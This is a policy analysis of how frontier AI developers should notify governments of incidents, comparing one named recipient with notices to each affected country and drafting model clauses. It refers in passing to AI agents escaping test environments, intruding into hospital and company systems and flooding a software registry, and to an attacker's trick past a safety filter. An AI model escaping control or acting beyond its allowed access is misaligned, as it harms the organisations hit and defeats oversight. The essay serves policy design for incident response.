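It is also hard to identify which countries an AI incident might affect. After a nuclear accident, the countries downwind are at the greatest risk, but an AI agent can reach a distant country as soon as a neighbouring one. When OpenAI's agents flooded the RubyGems registry with software packages, programmers anywhere in the world could have downloaded them. In such a case, "States which may be affected" would mean almost every state, so the phrase would not help a developer decide which governments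 to notify.

Governments also have fewer ways to discover an AI incident that a developer has not reported. Europe's radiation monitors detected the ruthenium without Russia's help, and doctors can recognise an unusual disease even if a ministry does not report it. The victim of an AI intrusion may not notice it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI sent an email. Kierans and colleagues add that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. Ortega's proposal would not fill this gap because it covers only publicly released models.

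Government-to-government reporting has another weakness for frontier AI, because a home government can pass on only what it knows. States license nuclear plants and airlines and require them to report accidents, but no US federal statute requires frontier developers to send warnings. A treaty modelled on the nuclear one would therefore oblige the US government to forward warnings it might not receive.

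National security may also make governments less willing to share. The nuclear treaty lists reactors, waste and power sources in spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is both a commercial product and a potential weapon, so a government might resist telling rivals what the model did and how.

Capability notifications are the hardest to fit into these regimes. The nuclear treaty covers a *likely* release and the Cyber Resilience Act covers a flaw that attackers are already using, so both can require a warning before the worst harm occurs. But both duties start with an event at a known facility or in a known product on the market. A finding that an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen involves no such event, so these regimes' connecting factors give little guidance on which foreign governments to tell.

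## Is it better to name one government or the relevant bodies in each country of operation?

Deciding whom a developer must notify is hardest in a text that applies to the developer in more than one country, such as a company's safety policy, a treaty or a law of the developer's home country. The text can name one government, usually the home government, or require the developer to notify the relevant bodies in each country where it operates.

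The case for notifying each country is strongest when "country of operation" means an affected country or, for a capability finding, a country where the developer sells its models.

### Proving a breach

A duty to notify one named agency is easier to enforce, because the agency can check its own records to see whether a report arrived. If the duty is to notify "relevant bodies", a company that told any official in any country has some basis for arguing that it complied.

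Supporters of notifying each country can answer that a connecting factor, such as the location of the computer, removes the vagueness. A duty to notify the national cyber agency of every country where an agent entered a computer is nearly as easy to check as a duty to notify one office in Washington. The only additional fact a prosecutor would have to prove is that the developer knew, or should have known, where the computer was.

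It also matters who can enforce the duty. If a developer only has to notify its home government, another affected country can't claim a breach when it isn't told. For example, a duty to notify only the US government might be of no use to Australia, even if it were very easy to prove in an American court.

Lawyers tend to give this argument more weight than the incidents of 2026 seem to justify. The main disputes over Hugging Face and RubyGems were about whether the events had to be reported, since it was already clear who would receive the reports.

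### Speed and the power to act

A developer with one number to call can find it before anything goes wrong. Ortega suggests permanent contact points at both the company and the agency, with 24-hour emergency phone lines like those American nuclear and aviation authorities already run. The agency would also coordinate the response. Ortega cites the US aviation regulator as a precedent for quick containment, because it shut down American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001.

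That power ended at the border, since only Canada could close Canadian airspace. The same problem arises when an AI agent is loose in several countries. The home government has the most influence over the developer, but only the affected country's government can inspect a hospital's network or order a company to disconnect a server.

A national cyber agency can do things that a developer cannot. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a programme that looks for systems with flaws that ransomware gangs exploit, and warns their owners. If CISA can't tell who owns a system, it can use a subpoena to find out. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings to 1,248 organisations, and 852 vulnerabilities later appeared to have been fixed, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Some owners would presumably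 have fixed the flaws anyway, so the 852 figure overstates the effect of the warnings.

A developer that knows only the internet address of a computer its agent entered could use this kind of help. But CISA could not easily provide it for a server in Munich, where an American subpoena has no direct force. If an intrusion is still going on, the developer should notify the affected country's cyber agency directly, because going through Washington would add delay without adding any power over the German server.

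How useful a single recipient is also depends on its authority. Arnold and Llerena argue that American states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. They point out that if a report stays in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

### Secrecy

A notice about an agent that escaped from a test may describe how to repeat the escape, and a notice about a biological capability could be far more dangerous. Each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. If each of 40 governments had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and in reality a few careless governments would account for most of the risk, but the calculation illustrates why security officials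 prefer short distribution lists.

A single recipient can leak too. In December 2020, the Department of Homeland Security alerted agencies to a hacking campaign that GAO describes as one of the most widespread and sophisticated ever conducted against the federal government. The attackers had tampered with an update from the software company SolarWinds that nearly 18,000 of its customers received. An agency that held every developer's most dangerous findings would be a very attractive target for a similar attack.

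The better answer to the secrecy argument is that different recipients need different information. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training runs only to governments, while information on incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards could also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer could similarly give different information to different countries. The Australian hospital in the hypothetical case needs to know which system the agent entered, when, and what traces to look for, but it doesn't need instructions for escaping the developer's test environment.

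This has limits. If the agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw, the hospital cannot fix the flaw without learning what it is. Sometimes the most sensitive fact is that a model can do something at all.

Too much secrecy is also harmful, because outsiders often notice what officials miss. Arnold and Llerena consider outside experts invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach. Most of those experts work outside government, and they could contribute only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published some of the facts.

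Although secrecy is a good reason to limit who receives a capability finding, it does little to justify keeping a government from learning that an agent has been inside its own computers.

### The claim of affected states

The best argument for notifying each country is that a government can't protect people from a risk it doesn't know about. If an AI agent enters a hospital's computer systems, that country's government is responsible for the patients, even though the country did not create the risk and probably had no chance to regulate it. Once notified, even a health ministry with no AI specialists can tell the hospital to switch to paper records for the night.

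None of the three American state acts requires an office to warn a foreign government. American law therefore gives little support to one possible argument for a single recipient, that the home government will pass the warning on to the affected country. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

The claim weakens as more countries are affected. If an attack hits one hospital, one government has an urgent interest in a direct call. If an agent puts malicious packages in a public software registry, almost every government has a small interest, and a published warning would serve them better than nearly 200 separate notices. Arnold and Llerena similarly want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies when a software flaw affects many of them at once.

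The claim is even weaker for capability findings. Every country is a possible victim of a model that can help design a pathogen, so no country can point to a harm specific to it. An early warning would still be useful, for example to a government that wants its banks to repair old systems before a skilled hacking model goes on sale. But the developer could provide that warning by publishing a short description of what the model can do.

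### Conflicts between laws

Two governments can impose conflicting legal requirements on a developer. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Export controls can cover technical information as well as products, so a developer might need a licence to send a foreign regulator a detailed notice about a controlled model. If the regulator's law required the notice within 72 hours and the licence took a month, the developer would have to break one of the two laws.

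Such conflicts could become more common. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the Super Intelligence Force, has promised to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. A developer in a dispute with Washington might then hesitate to send a foreign agency anything that American officials had not approved.

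A duty to notify only the home government avoids the problem within one text, because a government is unlikely to punish a company for a notice it demanded. But the text can't cancel other countries' laws. If Congress named the Commerce Department as the only American recipient, OpenAI would still have to report to the EU's AI Office, and the American law would leave that conflict unaddressed.

So far, export law has been more a worry than an obstacle. OpenAI notified both the European Commission and Services Australia in 2026, and said it delayed the Australian notice because it wanted more facts. A short notice giving the time, the place and the systems involved should rarely contain anything that export law controls. A full account of how a model discovers unknown software flaws is more likely to.

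A secrecy order would be harder to work around than an export control because it could forbid the developer to reveal that anything had happened. A duty to notify the affected country gives the developer a legal reason to challenge its own government's order, or at least to ask permission to send a warning without technical details.

### Governments that might misuse a report

If a developer has users in 40 countries, some of those countries probably have security services that hack journalists or neighbouring states. If the developer had to report capability findings to the relevant authorities in each country of operation, those services might learn that a new model can break into banking software, and perhaps how to make it do so. This is the most serious objection to the wording, and I see no good reply to it for detailed capability reports.

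The home government can misuse a report too. Its intelligence agencies might keep a newly discovered software flaw secret so they can exploit it. Officials might also use a damaging report to pressure a company they dislike.

Transformer's account of the export controls on Mythos and Fable describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which the government's own technical evaluations had little effect. A developer that expects politics to decide the government's response has less reason to describe its next model frankly, even though blocking a dangerous model may be the right response to a warning.

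For incidents, the danger of misuse is much smaller. When an agent breaks into a ministry's computer, the government already controls that computer and its logs. The notice mainly adds whose agent was responsible and what to look for, and a hostile service could use little of this against anyone else.

Excluding a government from all notices would also leave its people unprotected. If an agent were interfering with a hospital in an authoritarian country, its patients would need the warning as much as patients anywhere else. The developer could tell the hospital and the health authority how to stop the agent without telling the security services how it works.

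### The burden of parallel reports

American cybersecurity law shows how quickly reporting duties accumulate. In September 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 existing requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 federal agencies (Insurance Journal, *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline 'Hodgepodge' of Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2023). Proposed rules brought the total to 52 (The Record, *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal*). Robert Silvers, the DHS official in charge of the review, called the rules "too much of a patchwork". The review reached Congress eight months late because, officials told the Government Accountability Office, clearance between agencies took longer than expected.

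All of these requirements come from one government. Naming only "the United States" would therefore do little to reduce a developer's paperwork, since dozens of federal rules could still require the report. Reducing it would mean naming one office and persuading the others to accept the report filed there.

A newer count suggests that the duplication continues. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identified 117 federal regulations, 80 of which shared a type of reporting requirement with at least one other. The count also covers other requirements, such as filing a cybersecurity plan, so it cannot show whether the number of incident-reporting rules has risen since 2023.

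Congress tried to create a central recipient in 2022 by passing a law that requires many companies in critical sectors, including energy and health care, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA planned to issue the final rule by October 2025. On 1 October 2026 the rule was still awaiting review by other agencies, and it will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The US government has taken almost five years to set up one recipient for a familiar kind of incident within its own borders.

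A company will not need to report separately to CISA if it has already reported to a federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2026 that GAO had warned the new rule would worsen existing redundancy if the government did not harmonise its regulations. Adding a central office without removing existing recipients gives companies one more body to notify. Industry participants have suggested to GAO that, in the long term, a single entity should have primary authority over the agencies that enforce cyber rules.

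An international duty to notify could be more burdensome than a national one, because no president or congress could make 40 governments agree on one form. The GDPR already requires some foreign companies to notify more than twenty authorities of a single data breach. But frontier developers are few and rich, and OpenAI contacted more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities in 2026, so a company like that can notify a dozen governments.

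Staff time in the first day or two is the more serious constraint, because the people who can explain the incident are often the ones trying to stop it. Where rapid reporting would interfere with containment, Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first and a thorough report later. Sending the same short notice to five cyber agencies should take minutes once someone has found the addresses, whereas filling in five detailed forms with different definitions could take an engineer all night.

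### Recipients that change their names

Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute could be a key recipient of developers' reports. The Biden administration had announced this small testing body in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A drafter who took the name from the 2024 paper would have had to update it twice within about two years.

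The 2025 change of name would have caused little trouble. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role more or less unchanged, and it remained the industry's primary contact in the government. A court could easily have worked out which body the old name meant.

Abolishing the recipient would cause more trouble, because the developer might have nobody to notify until another agency took over. But American experience suggests that losing the duty itself is a bigger danger than either. The Commerce Department still exists, but the 2023 executive order that required developers to report to it has been revoked.

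Neutral wording stays accurate when an agency is renamed or closed because it doesn't name one. Google DeepMind's reference to "appropriate government authorities" would still make sense if every AI office in Washington closed. That phrase is also durable partly because it commits the company to so little. A text that named an agency in each of 40 countries would probably always contain at least one mistake, so a duty to notify each country has to describe the agencies by their function.

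### Political control of the recipient

The Commerce Department describes CAISSI as part of NIST, an agency with a long technical tradition. But on 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

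According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former government officials said in November that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on anonymous sources. Neither shows that anyone has changed a finding or hidden a report.

Other signs of political control are easier to verify. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director four days into his tenure. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to send a damaging report to the same officials, while a company the administration favours might expect them to keep its report quiet.

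There is a case for closeness, however. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, because its budget is only $10 million a year and, as Transformer notes, nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to its advice. That budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's by the Associated Press's figures and about a sixth by Transformer's. An urgent warning is also more likely to produce action if it reaches someone who can call the president.

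The British AI Security Institute has close political ties too. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer treats such links as a source of influence. But outsiders can see some of the institute's work, which seems to be the important difference. Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

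Notifying several governments makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a report, which helps when a single recipient is under political pressure. But it does not guarantee that any recipient will be impartial. A developer that can choose which bodies are "relevant" may choose the friendliest. A duty to notify every affected country removes that choice, but it does not protect against a politicised home agency when a capability finding goes only to that agency.

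### The case for a national-security recipient

Ortega's 2025 proposal is the most detailed argument for sending AI incident reports to one powerful agency of the home government. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the agency within 24 hours.

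The agency would then coordinate the emergency response. Afterwards, it could demand documents and access to the model to find the cause. It could also require every relevant developer, including those not involved in the incident, to strengthen its safeguards.

Ortega illustrates this with an attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees and calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet succeeded and passes details of the attacker to the police. Twenty days later it begins to investigate and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's safety filter. It then orders developers to test their models against that trick.

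This example strongly supports naming one recipient. The agency's orders apply to several companies at once, whereas a regulator that only received a copy of the notice could do little beyond protecting the grid. Ortega also suggests that the agency might review the national security cases before release. If so, it would already know a good deal about the model when the developer called, unlike an office in another country.

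Ortega's proposal does not say which agency should receive the notices or whether that agency would have the technical skill to investigate. CAISSI has the skill, according to Transformer, but lacks the money and authority. A larger security agency has more of both but might have to hire the specialists. The proposed agency would also investigate incidents and order changes. American aviation gives those two jobs to separate bodies so that the investigators have no regulatory powers.

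The main objection is that foreign victims would depend on the home government's goodwill. If the grid in the example were in Germany, the American agency would have to decide whether to warn the German government, and the proposal would not require it to. The agency exists to protect American national security, and its staff might delay the warning to protect an investigation or to avoid revealing what an American model can do.

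There may also be a commercial conflict. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, its new tasks included representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. A report that an American model had attacked a German company would be strong evidence for stricter German regulation, so a body with that task is an uncomfortable choice to decide whether Germany is told.

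A government that is notified of an incident will often be willing to warn others. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies benefit from sharing selected information about AI security incidents, so the United States would probably warn Germany. But most countries are not close allies of the United States. A hospital in Kenya could be just as badly affected as one in Germany, yet it would have a much weaker claim on Washington's attention.

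If an agency decided in secret not to warn another country, that country might never find out that it had a reason to complain, which would make the decision harder to correct. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration is framing decisions about model safety as national security matters that call for executive discretion and secrecy.

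Ortega's agency would still be a very good first recipient for many reports, and foreign countries would benefit whenever it made American developers fix a dangerous flaw. The objection is to making it the *only* recipient when the victims are abroad.

### Which wording suits which notice?

The better wording depends mainly on what the developer has to report. For an incident with known victims, the affected countries' need to protect their people outweighs the modest effort of sending several short notices. For a capability finding, the need for secrecy and the risk of misuse are reasons to notify one carefully chosen recipient, which can still share the information with trusted partners. The American and British institutes, for instance, have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer.

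A near miss leaves no one in need of help, so reporting it is useful for what officials can learn by comparing it with others. Ortega cites an American nuclear plant that had to report an eight-hour failure of a backup containment structure in 2024, although there was no sign of a meltdown. A regulator that sees every such report can spot patterns, but a foreign government that received only one would learn little from it. The exception is a near miss that exposes a weakness in someone else's system, because the owner needs to know about the weakness even if no one has exploited it.

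Stolen model weights are the hardest case. Thieves can copy the files and run the model anywhere without its safeguards, so every country is at risk and has a fair claim to a warning. But the thief may be working for a government, and a developer that had to notify every country of operation might have to notify the government behind the theft. An early leak could also alert the thieves to the investigation. The developer should therefore first notify a security agency in its home country and, if the theft took place abroad, the police there. It should notify other governments once the warning will no longer help the thieves.

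| Type of notice | Wording that suits it best | Main reason | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident with known victims | The responsible body in each affected country, as well as one named office at home | Each affected country can protect its own systems, while the home government has the most influence over the developer | The developer may not know every affected country in the first few hours |
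| Near miss | One named office | One body can compare many reports and find patterns | Other countries miss the lesson if the office doesn't share it |
| Capability finding | One named office with technical skill and good security | Wide distribution could spread dangerous knowledge or help a hostile government | Foreign governments depend on the office's goodwill |
| Stolen model weights | One named security agency at home and the police where the theft happened, with a later warning to other governments | An early leak could alert the thieves, who may work for a state | A late warning gives the thieves time to use the model elsewhere |

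## How can a duty be written to combine the two?

A single duty can name one office that always receives the report and also require the developer to warn affected countries directly. Drafters can write such a duty in several ways, each with a drawback.

### A default recipient and a rule for the rest

The basic way to combine the two is to name one office as the default recipient and also require the developer to notify the affected states. This keeps the duty easy to enforce and ensures that those states are warned directly. The clause should describe their agencies by function, such as "the national cyber agency".

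A combined duty requires at least one extra notice, which the developer may have to send while it is still working out where its agent went. A fair clause would start each country's deadline when the developer knows, or should know, that the incident affected someone there. Including "should know" prevents a developer from avoiding the duty by not looking, but lawyers will argue about how hard it should have looked.

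If the location is unclear, the duty can rank the factors that decide which country counts, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does. For an intrusion by an AI agent, the first factor could be where the affected organisation is based, and the second could be where the computer is. If the developer knows neither, the default recipient would have to trace the owner.

The order of the list affects which country is warned. Suppose the Australian hospital in the hypothetical case keeps its records on a rented server in Singapore. If the list starts with the server's location, the warning would go only to Singapore, although the patients are in Australia. Starting with the organisation's location fixes this, but can fail when a multinational has its headquarters in one country and the damaged factory in another. Any list that always selects a single country will sometimes select the wrong one, so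 the agency that receives the notice should have the power to pass it on.

### Keeping the recipient up to date

A successor clause requires the developer to notify the named agency "or any body that takes over its functions". It would have covered both name changes at the American testing centre now called CAISSI. It works less well if a government splits the agency's work between two others, or closes it without reassigning its work. The text therefore needs a fallback recipient, such as the head of the department that housed the agency.

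A successor clause can also send reports to a body the drafter would not have chosen. If the White House took over CAISI's testing work, developers would have to send their most sensitive findings there. A legislature could limit the clause to successors with technical staff and secure storage, but developers might then have to judge whether a new agency qualified.

Another option is to let an agency update the details by regulation. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency a narrow rulemaking power to refine what developers report as the technology changes. The agency could use the same power to publish a list of contact points at home and abroad, which would be much quicker to correct than a statute. But it could also use that power to remove a recipient it found inconvenient.

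### One report for several authorities

SB 53's equivalence clause lets a federal report replace a Californian one, and a similar clause could cover foreign reports. A developer that had reported to the EU's AI Office would then not have to write a second report for an American agency. The agency would have to compare its own rules with the EU's, and repeat the comparison whenever either changed. It should also require a copy, as New York does, because otherwise it would not receive the information.

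Copies are most useful if every authority accepts the same form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes such a form, designed by the OECD. The OECD collected 88 possible fields from four existing systems, kept the ten that appeared in at least three, and added 19 others that supplied important details.

Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The country where the incident occurred is one of the ten recurring fields, but it is optional. The date and the developer's name are also optional.

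These choices make sense for a public database, since a witness may not know whose model was involved, but they suit a developer's notice to a government less well. The country should be a mandatory field, and supporting material should not be required in the first few hours. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory, so a government could adopt the form and make the country mandatory without departing from the design.

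Financial regulators have gone into more detail. The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) is a form for banks and other financial firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, developed the form with industry. FIRE defines 87 items, including the authority receiving the report and the geographic spread of the incident, and sets out which belong in an initial, intermediate or final report. A machine-readable version lets different computer systems exchange the data.

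Authorities can leave out 39 of FIRE's 87 items, which makes it easier to adopt but less useful as a common form. If five authorities each choose a different set of optional items, a company must still fill in five different forms, though they share definitions. The problem would be much smaller for a first notice about an AI incident, which might need only six fields.

FIRE can also be useful without any government adopting it. A bank and its suppliers can agree that the suppliers will use the format to report failures that affect their services. A frontier developer that supplies a model to the bank could therefore file FIRE reports under a contract. But the reports would go to the bank, and it would be up to the bank to tell its regulator.

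A single reporting point goes further than a common form, because the developer files once and a platform delivers the notice to several authorities. The EU has one for digital products. A single reporting point saves companies from having to find each authority's address, but someone has to run it around the clock, and every government involved has to trust its security. A break-in could expose every developer's reports at once.

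### Sharing a notice under confidentiality terms

According to Arnold and Llerena, Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows onward sharing of information between the EU and countries with which the Commission and the member states have made confidentiality agreements. They expect the AI Office to receive information that would be useful for American public safety and cybersecurity, and they urge the United States to invest in a system for sharing it.

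Article 78(5) permits sharing but does not require it. A government has to negotiate an agreement first, which will be easier for a rich ally of the EU than for Kenya. Even with an agreement, the Commission can decide not to send a particular report.

More broadly, Arnold and Llerena advise getting information to people who can assess, verify and act on it. For unreleased models and national security risks, they think this will often mean the federal government. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, though these may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They also want the authorities that receive reports to have investigative powers, and expect governments to need more staff and some help from independent auditors.

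In return, they would give companies clear confidentiality rules and let them anonymise and combine some reports. Anonymised reports can show officials a trend, but they don't help a hospital that needs to know whose agent is in its network.

None of the seven main recommendations in GovAI's September brief concerns which government to notify, but three of them affect the answer:

- GovAI wants more reliable ways to identify the agent behind an incident. A country that detected an intrusion itself could then contact the right developer without waiting for a notice.
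- It wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, with somebody checking that they do and making sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. This is easier if one office receives every report, which is a good argument for a default recipient.
- It recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. If only the first country offers this protection, onward sharing could expose the company to a penalty in the second. A sharing agreement should therefore specify whether the receiving government may use a notice as evidence against the developer.

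### What the international arrangements require

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, already has a reporting framework that came out of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* page describes it as a voluntary way to encourage transparency among organisations developing advanced AI. It is meant to make companies' measures for reducing risk easier to compare, so Australia would not learn from it that an agent had entered a hospital's system.

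In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel could be valuable, since most leading developers are based in those two countries, but it doesn't require a developer to tell either government anything. It also leaves out every other country that an American or Chinese AI agent might affect.

| Arrangement | What it obliges anyone to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
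| OECD incident form | Nothing; it complements national rules and names no government as recipient | The OECD encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to use it for public submissions to its own incident database |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Nothing; companies take part voluntarily | Launched |
| Financial Stability Board's FIRE | Nothing; it sets no triggers or deadlines, and the Board collects no reports | Each authority decides whether to adopt it, and the Board plans to review experience in 2027 |
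| Article 78(5) of the AI Act | Nothing; it permits sharing under confidentiality agreements | No known use for a frontier AI incident |
| US–China incident channel | Nothing on the part of developers | Announced in September 2026, with no known use |

None of the five requires a frontier developer to notify a government. A drafter can borrow fields from the two forms and rely on Article 78(5) for some onward sharing, but the duty has to come from a law or a company's own promise.

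### A short first notice, with details later

A warning requires much less information than an explanation, so the first notice could give the time of the incident, the countries and systems affected, whether the agent is still active, what traces to look for, and a person to call. A later report could explain the cause. Under such a duty, OpenAI could have warned Services Australia without waiting for more facts.

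Industry should find the split acceptable because a short notice doesn't require a company to have found the root cause or assessed the full impact. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they require these findings before a company has them.

Some early notices will be wrong, and a small cyber agency may spend a night investigating a false alarm. The developer should be able to correct a notice without being penalized for honest mistakes. Otherwise, its lawyers will want to check every word before anyone sends it.

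Arnold and Llerena think a small number of severe incidents need a rapid response, while many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow more relaxed deadlines. Relaxed deadlines are sensible for the full report, but the case for them is weaker for the first notice, because OpenAI's agents also broke into accounts on other services whose owners could have used an early warning.

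### When does an incident need an international response?

Notifying the affected states is less helpful if a danger could spread almost anywhere. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a test for these cases. It has three possible outcomes: "escalate", which calls for an international response; "alert", which calls for information or support; and "discard". The assessor works through eight criteria:

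1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? An uncertain answer does not end the assessment.
2. Is the system in scope? The test as written excludes no field, not even military use.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did a model itself escape that control? If so, escalate immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
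4. Does the incident share a cause with others? If so, assess their combined harm.
5. Has a recognised type of harm reached one of the top two levels of a five-level severity scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does containing the spread, or warning countries exposed to it, require international coordination? If so, escalate.
7. Would irreversible harm have consequences in other countries that call for coordination? If so, escalate.
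8. Did a near miss reveal a danger that others still face? If so, issue an alert. Otherwise, discard the case.

The case for an international response rests on three limits of a single authority. The authority may see only part of the incident, for example if a company trains a system in one country, customers use it in another and the harm occurs in a third. It may have no power to act on the problem it sees. The incident may also spread faster than governments can coordinate.

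Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten documented cases. The result was "escalate" for five, "alert" for two and "discard" for three. A state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries was rated "escalate". An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, was rated only "alert", although it contained about 1.5 million login tokens.

The results are a useful check on the design but not strong evidence that it would work in an emergency. There were only ten cases, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. They also discarded a case about military targeting software, which is hard to reconcile with a test that excludes no field.

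The researchers also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. They treated the AI system as a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. A developer's failure to warn can therefore fall outside the test even if the consequences are terrible.

The test is more persuasive on when to send a notice. Developers usually see a danger first but may never see the harm it causes, so a duty that waits for confirmed harm can come too late. For example, a company can discover that somebody has stolen its model without knowing what the thief will do with it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary by Gomez and Machado, recommends working out who can observe each stage of an incident before choosing when to escalate it.

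The researchers leave open which institution should apply the test. The test would work best as an instruction to the default recipient, which would warn partner governments beyond the affected states whenever the outcome was "escalate". Requiring the developer to answer eight questions before calling anyone would defeat the purpose of a short first notice. In the hypothetical case, the agent's escape would probably meet the third criterion, so the office would not have to wait for evidence of harm to the hospital.

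### Three clauses applied to the example

The clauses below are hypothetical provisions of a US federal statute. In each, a "serious incident" includes any unauthorised entry by a developer's agent into another organisation's computer. The clauses don't cover capability findings or stolen model weights, because reports of those need to go to fewer recipients.

One clause names a single authority:

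> The developer shall report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 24 hours of discovering it.

Another uses neutral wording:

> The developer shall report a serious incident to the relevant authorities within 24 hours of discovering it.

The combined clause is longer:

> (1) Within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, the developer shall send a first notice to CISA or any body that takes over its functions. (2) Within 24 hours of when it knows or should know which organisation the incident affected, the developer shall send the same notice to that organisation and to the national cyber agency of the country where the organisation is based or, if that is unknown, where the affected computer is. (3) If the developer cannot identify the organisation or the country, CISA shall try to do so and forward the notice. (4) The developer shall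 send CISA a full report within 14 days of discovery. CISA shall give an affected country, in confidence, the information that country needs to protect its systems.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's staff discover the escape and the intrusion in Germany at 9 a.m. on a Monday and trace the Australian hospital at 9 a.m. that Wednesday.

| | One named authority | "Relevant authorities" | Combined clause |
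|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told, and by when | CISA by 9 a.m. on Tuesday | At least one authority, which the developer chooses, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday | CISA, the German company and Germany's cyber agency by 9 a.m. on Tuesday; the hospital and Australia's cyber agency by 9 a.m. on Thursday; a full report to CISA within 14 days |
| Who may be missed | Germany, Australia and both victims | Any government the developer considers irrelevant, and both victims | Health officials in Australia, if the cyber agency doesn't call them |
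| What remains disputable | When the developer "discovered" the incident | Which countries and agencies are relevant, and whether one is enough | Whether the developer should have traced the hospital sooner, where a multinational is "based", and how much CISA must share |

The named-authority clause is the easiest to enforce, but it doesn't require the developer to update its report. On Tuesday the developer can meet the deadline by truthfully reporting an intrusion in Germany and nothing else. When staff trace the hospital on Wednesday, the clause doesn't require them to report it, so even CISA might not hear about Australia.

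Under the neutral clause, a careful developer could notify the same agencies as under the combined one, but a less careful developer could send the same report only to CISA and argue that it had complied.

Under the combined clause, the developer warns Australia three days after discovering the escape and one day after its staff traced the hospital. The clause's weak point is the time between the discovery and the tracing. If the computer logs already showed the hospital's name on Monday, the developer should have notified Australia by Tuesday, but Thursday may be reasonable if the staff had to decode the logs first. A regulator would need the logs to tell which was the case, so it would help if the law specified what data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends.

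The clause would not require the developer to notify Ireland, where it has an office, or the other countries where it has users. Those countries' systems are unharmed, so this is reasonable unless the incident calls for a wider response. The developer would still have to comply with other laws, including any duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

Congress could also state in the same law that export controls do not block the first notice, which would remove one of the conflicts a developer might face. Congress could not make a foreign agency keep the notice secret, so the full report should go abroad only under an agreement.

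A company could put the first two paragraphs of the combined clause in its own safety policy without waiting for Congress. It could not promise that CISA would track down a victim or forward a notice. It could instead promise to publish a warning, with the traces to look for, whenever it can't identify the affected organisation.

Some countries have no national cyber agency, or have one that doesn't answer calls at night. The developer could then call only the victim under the second paragraph. CISA could reduce this problem by keeping a list of contact points that other governments supply, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents, and by testing the phone numbers in advance.
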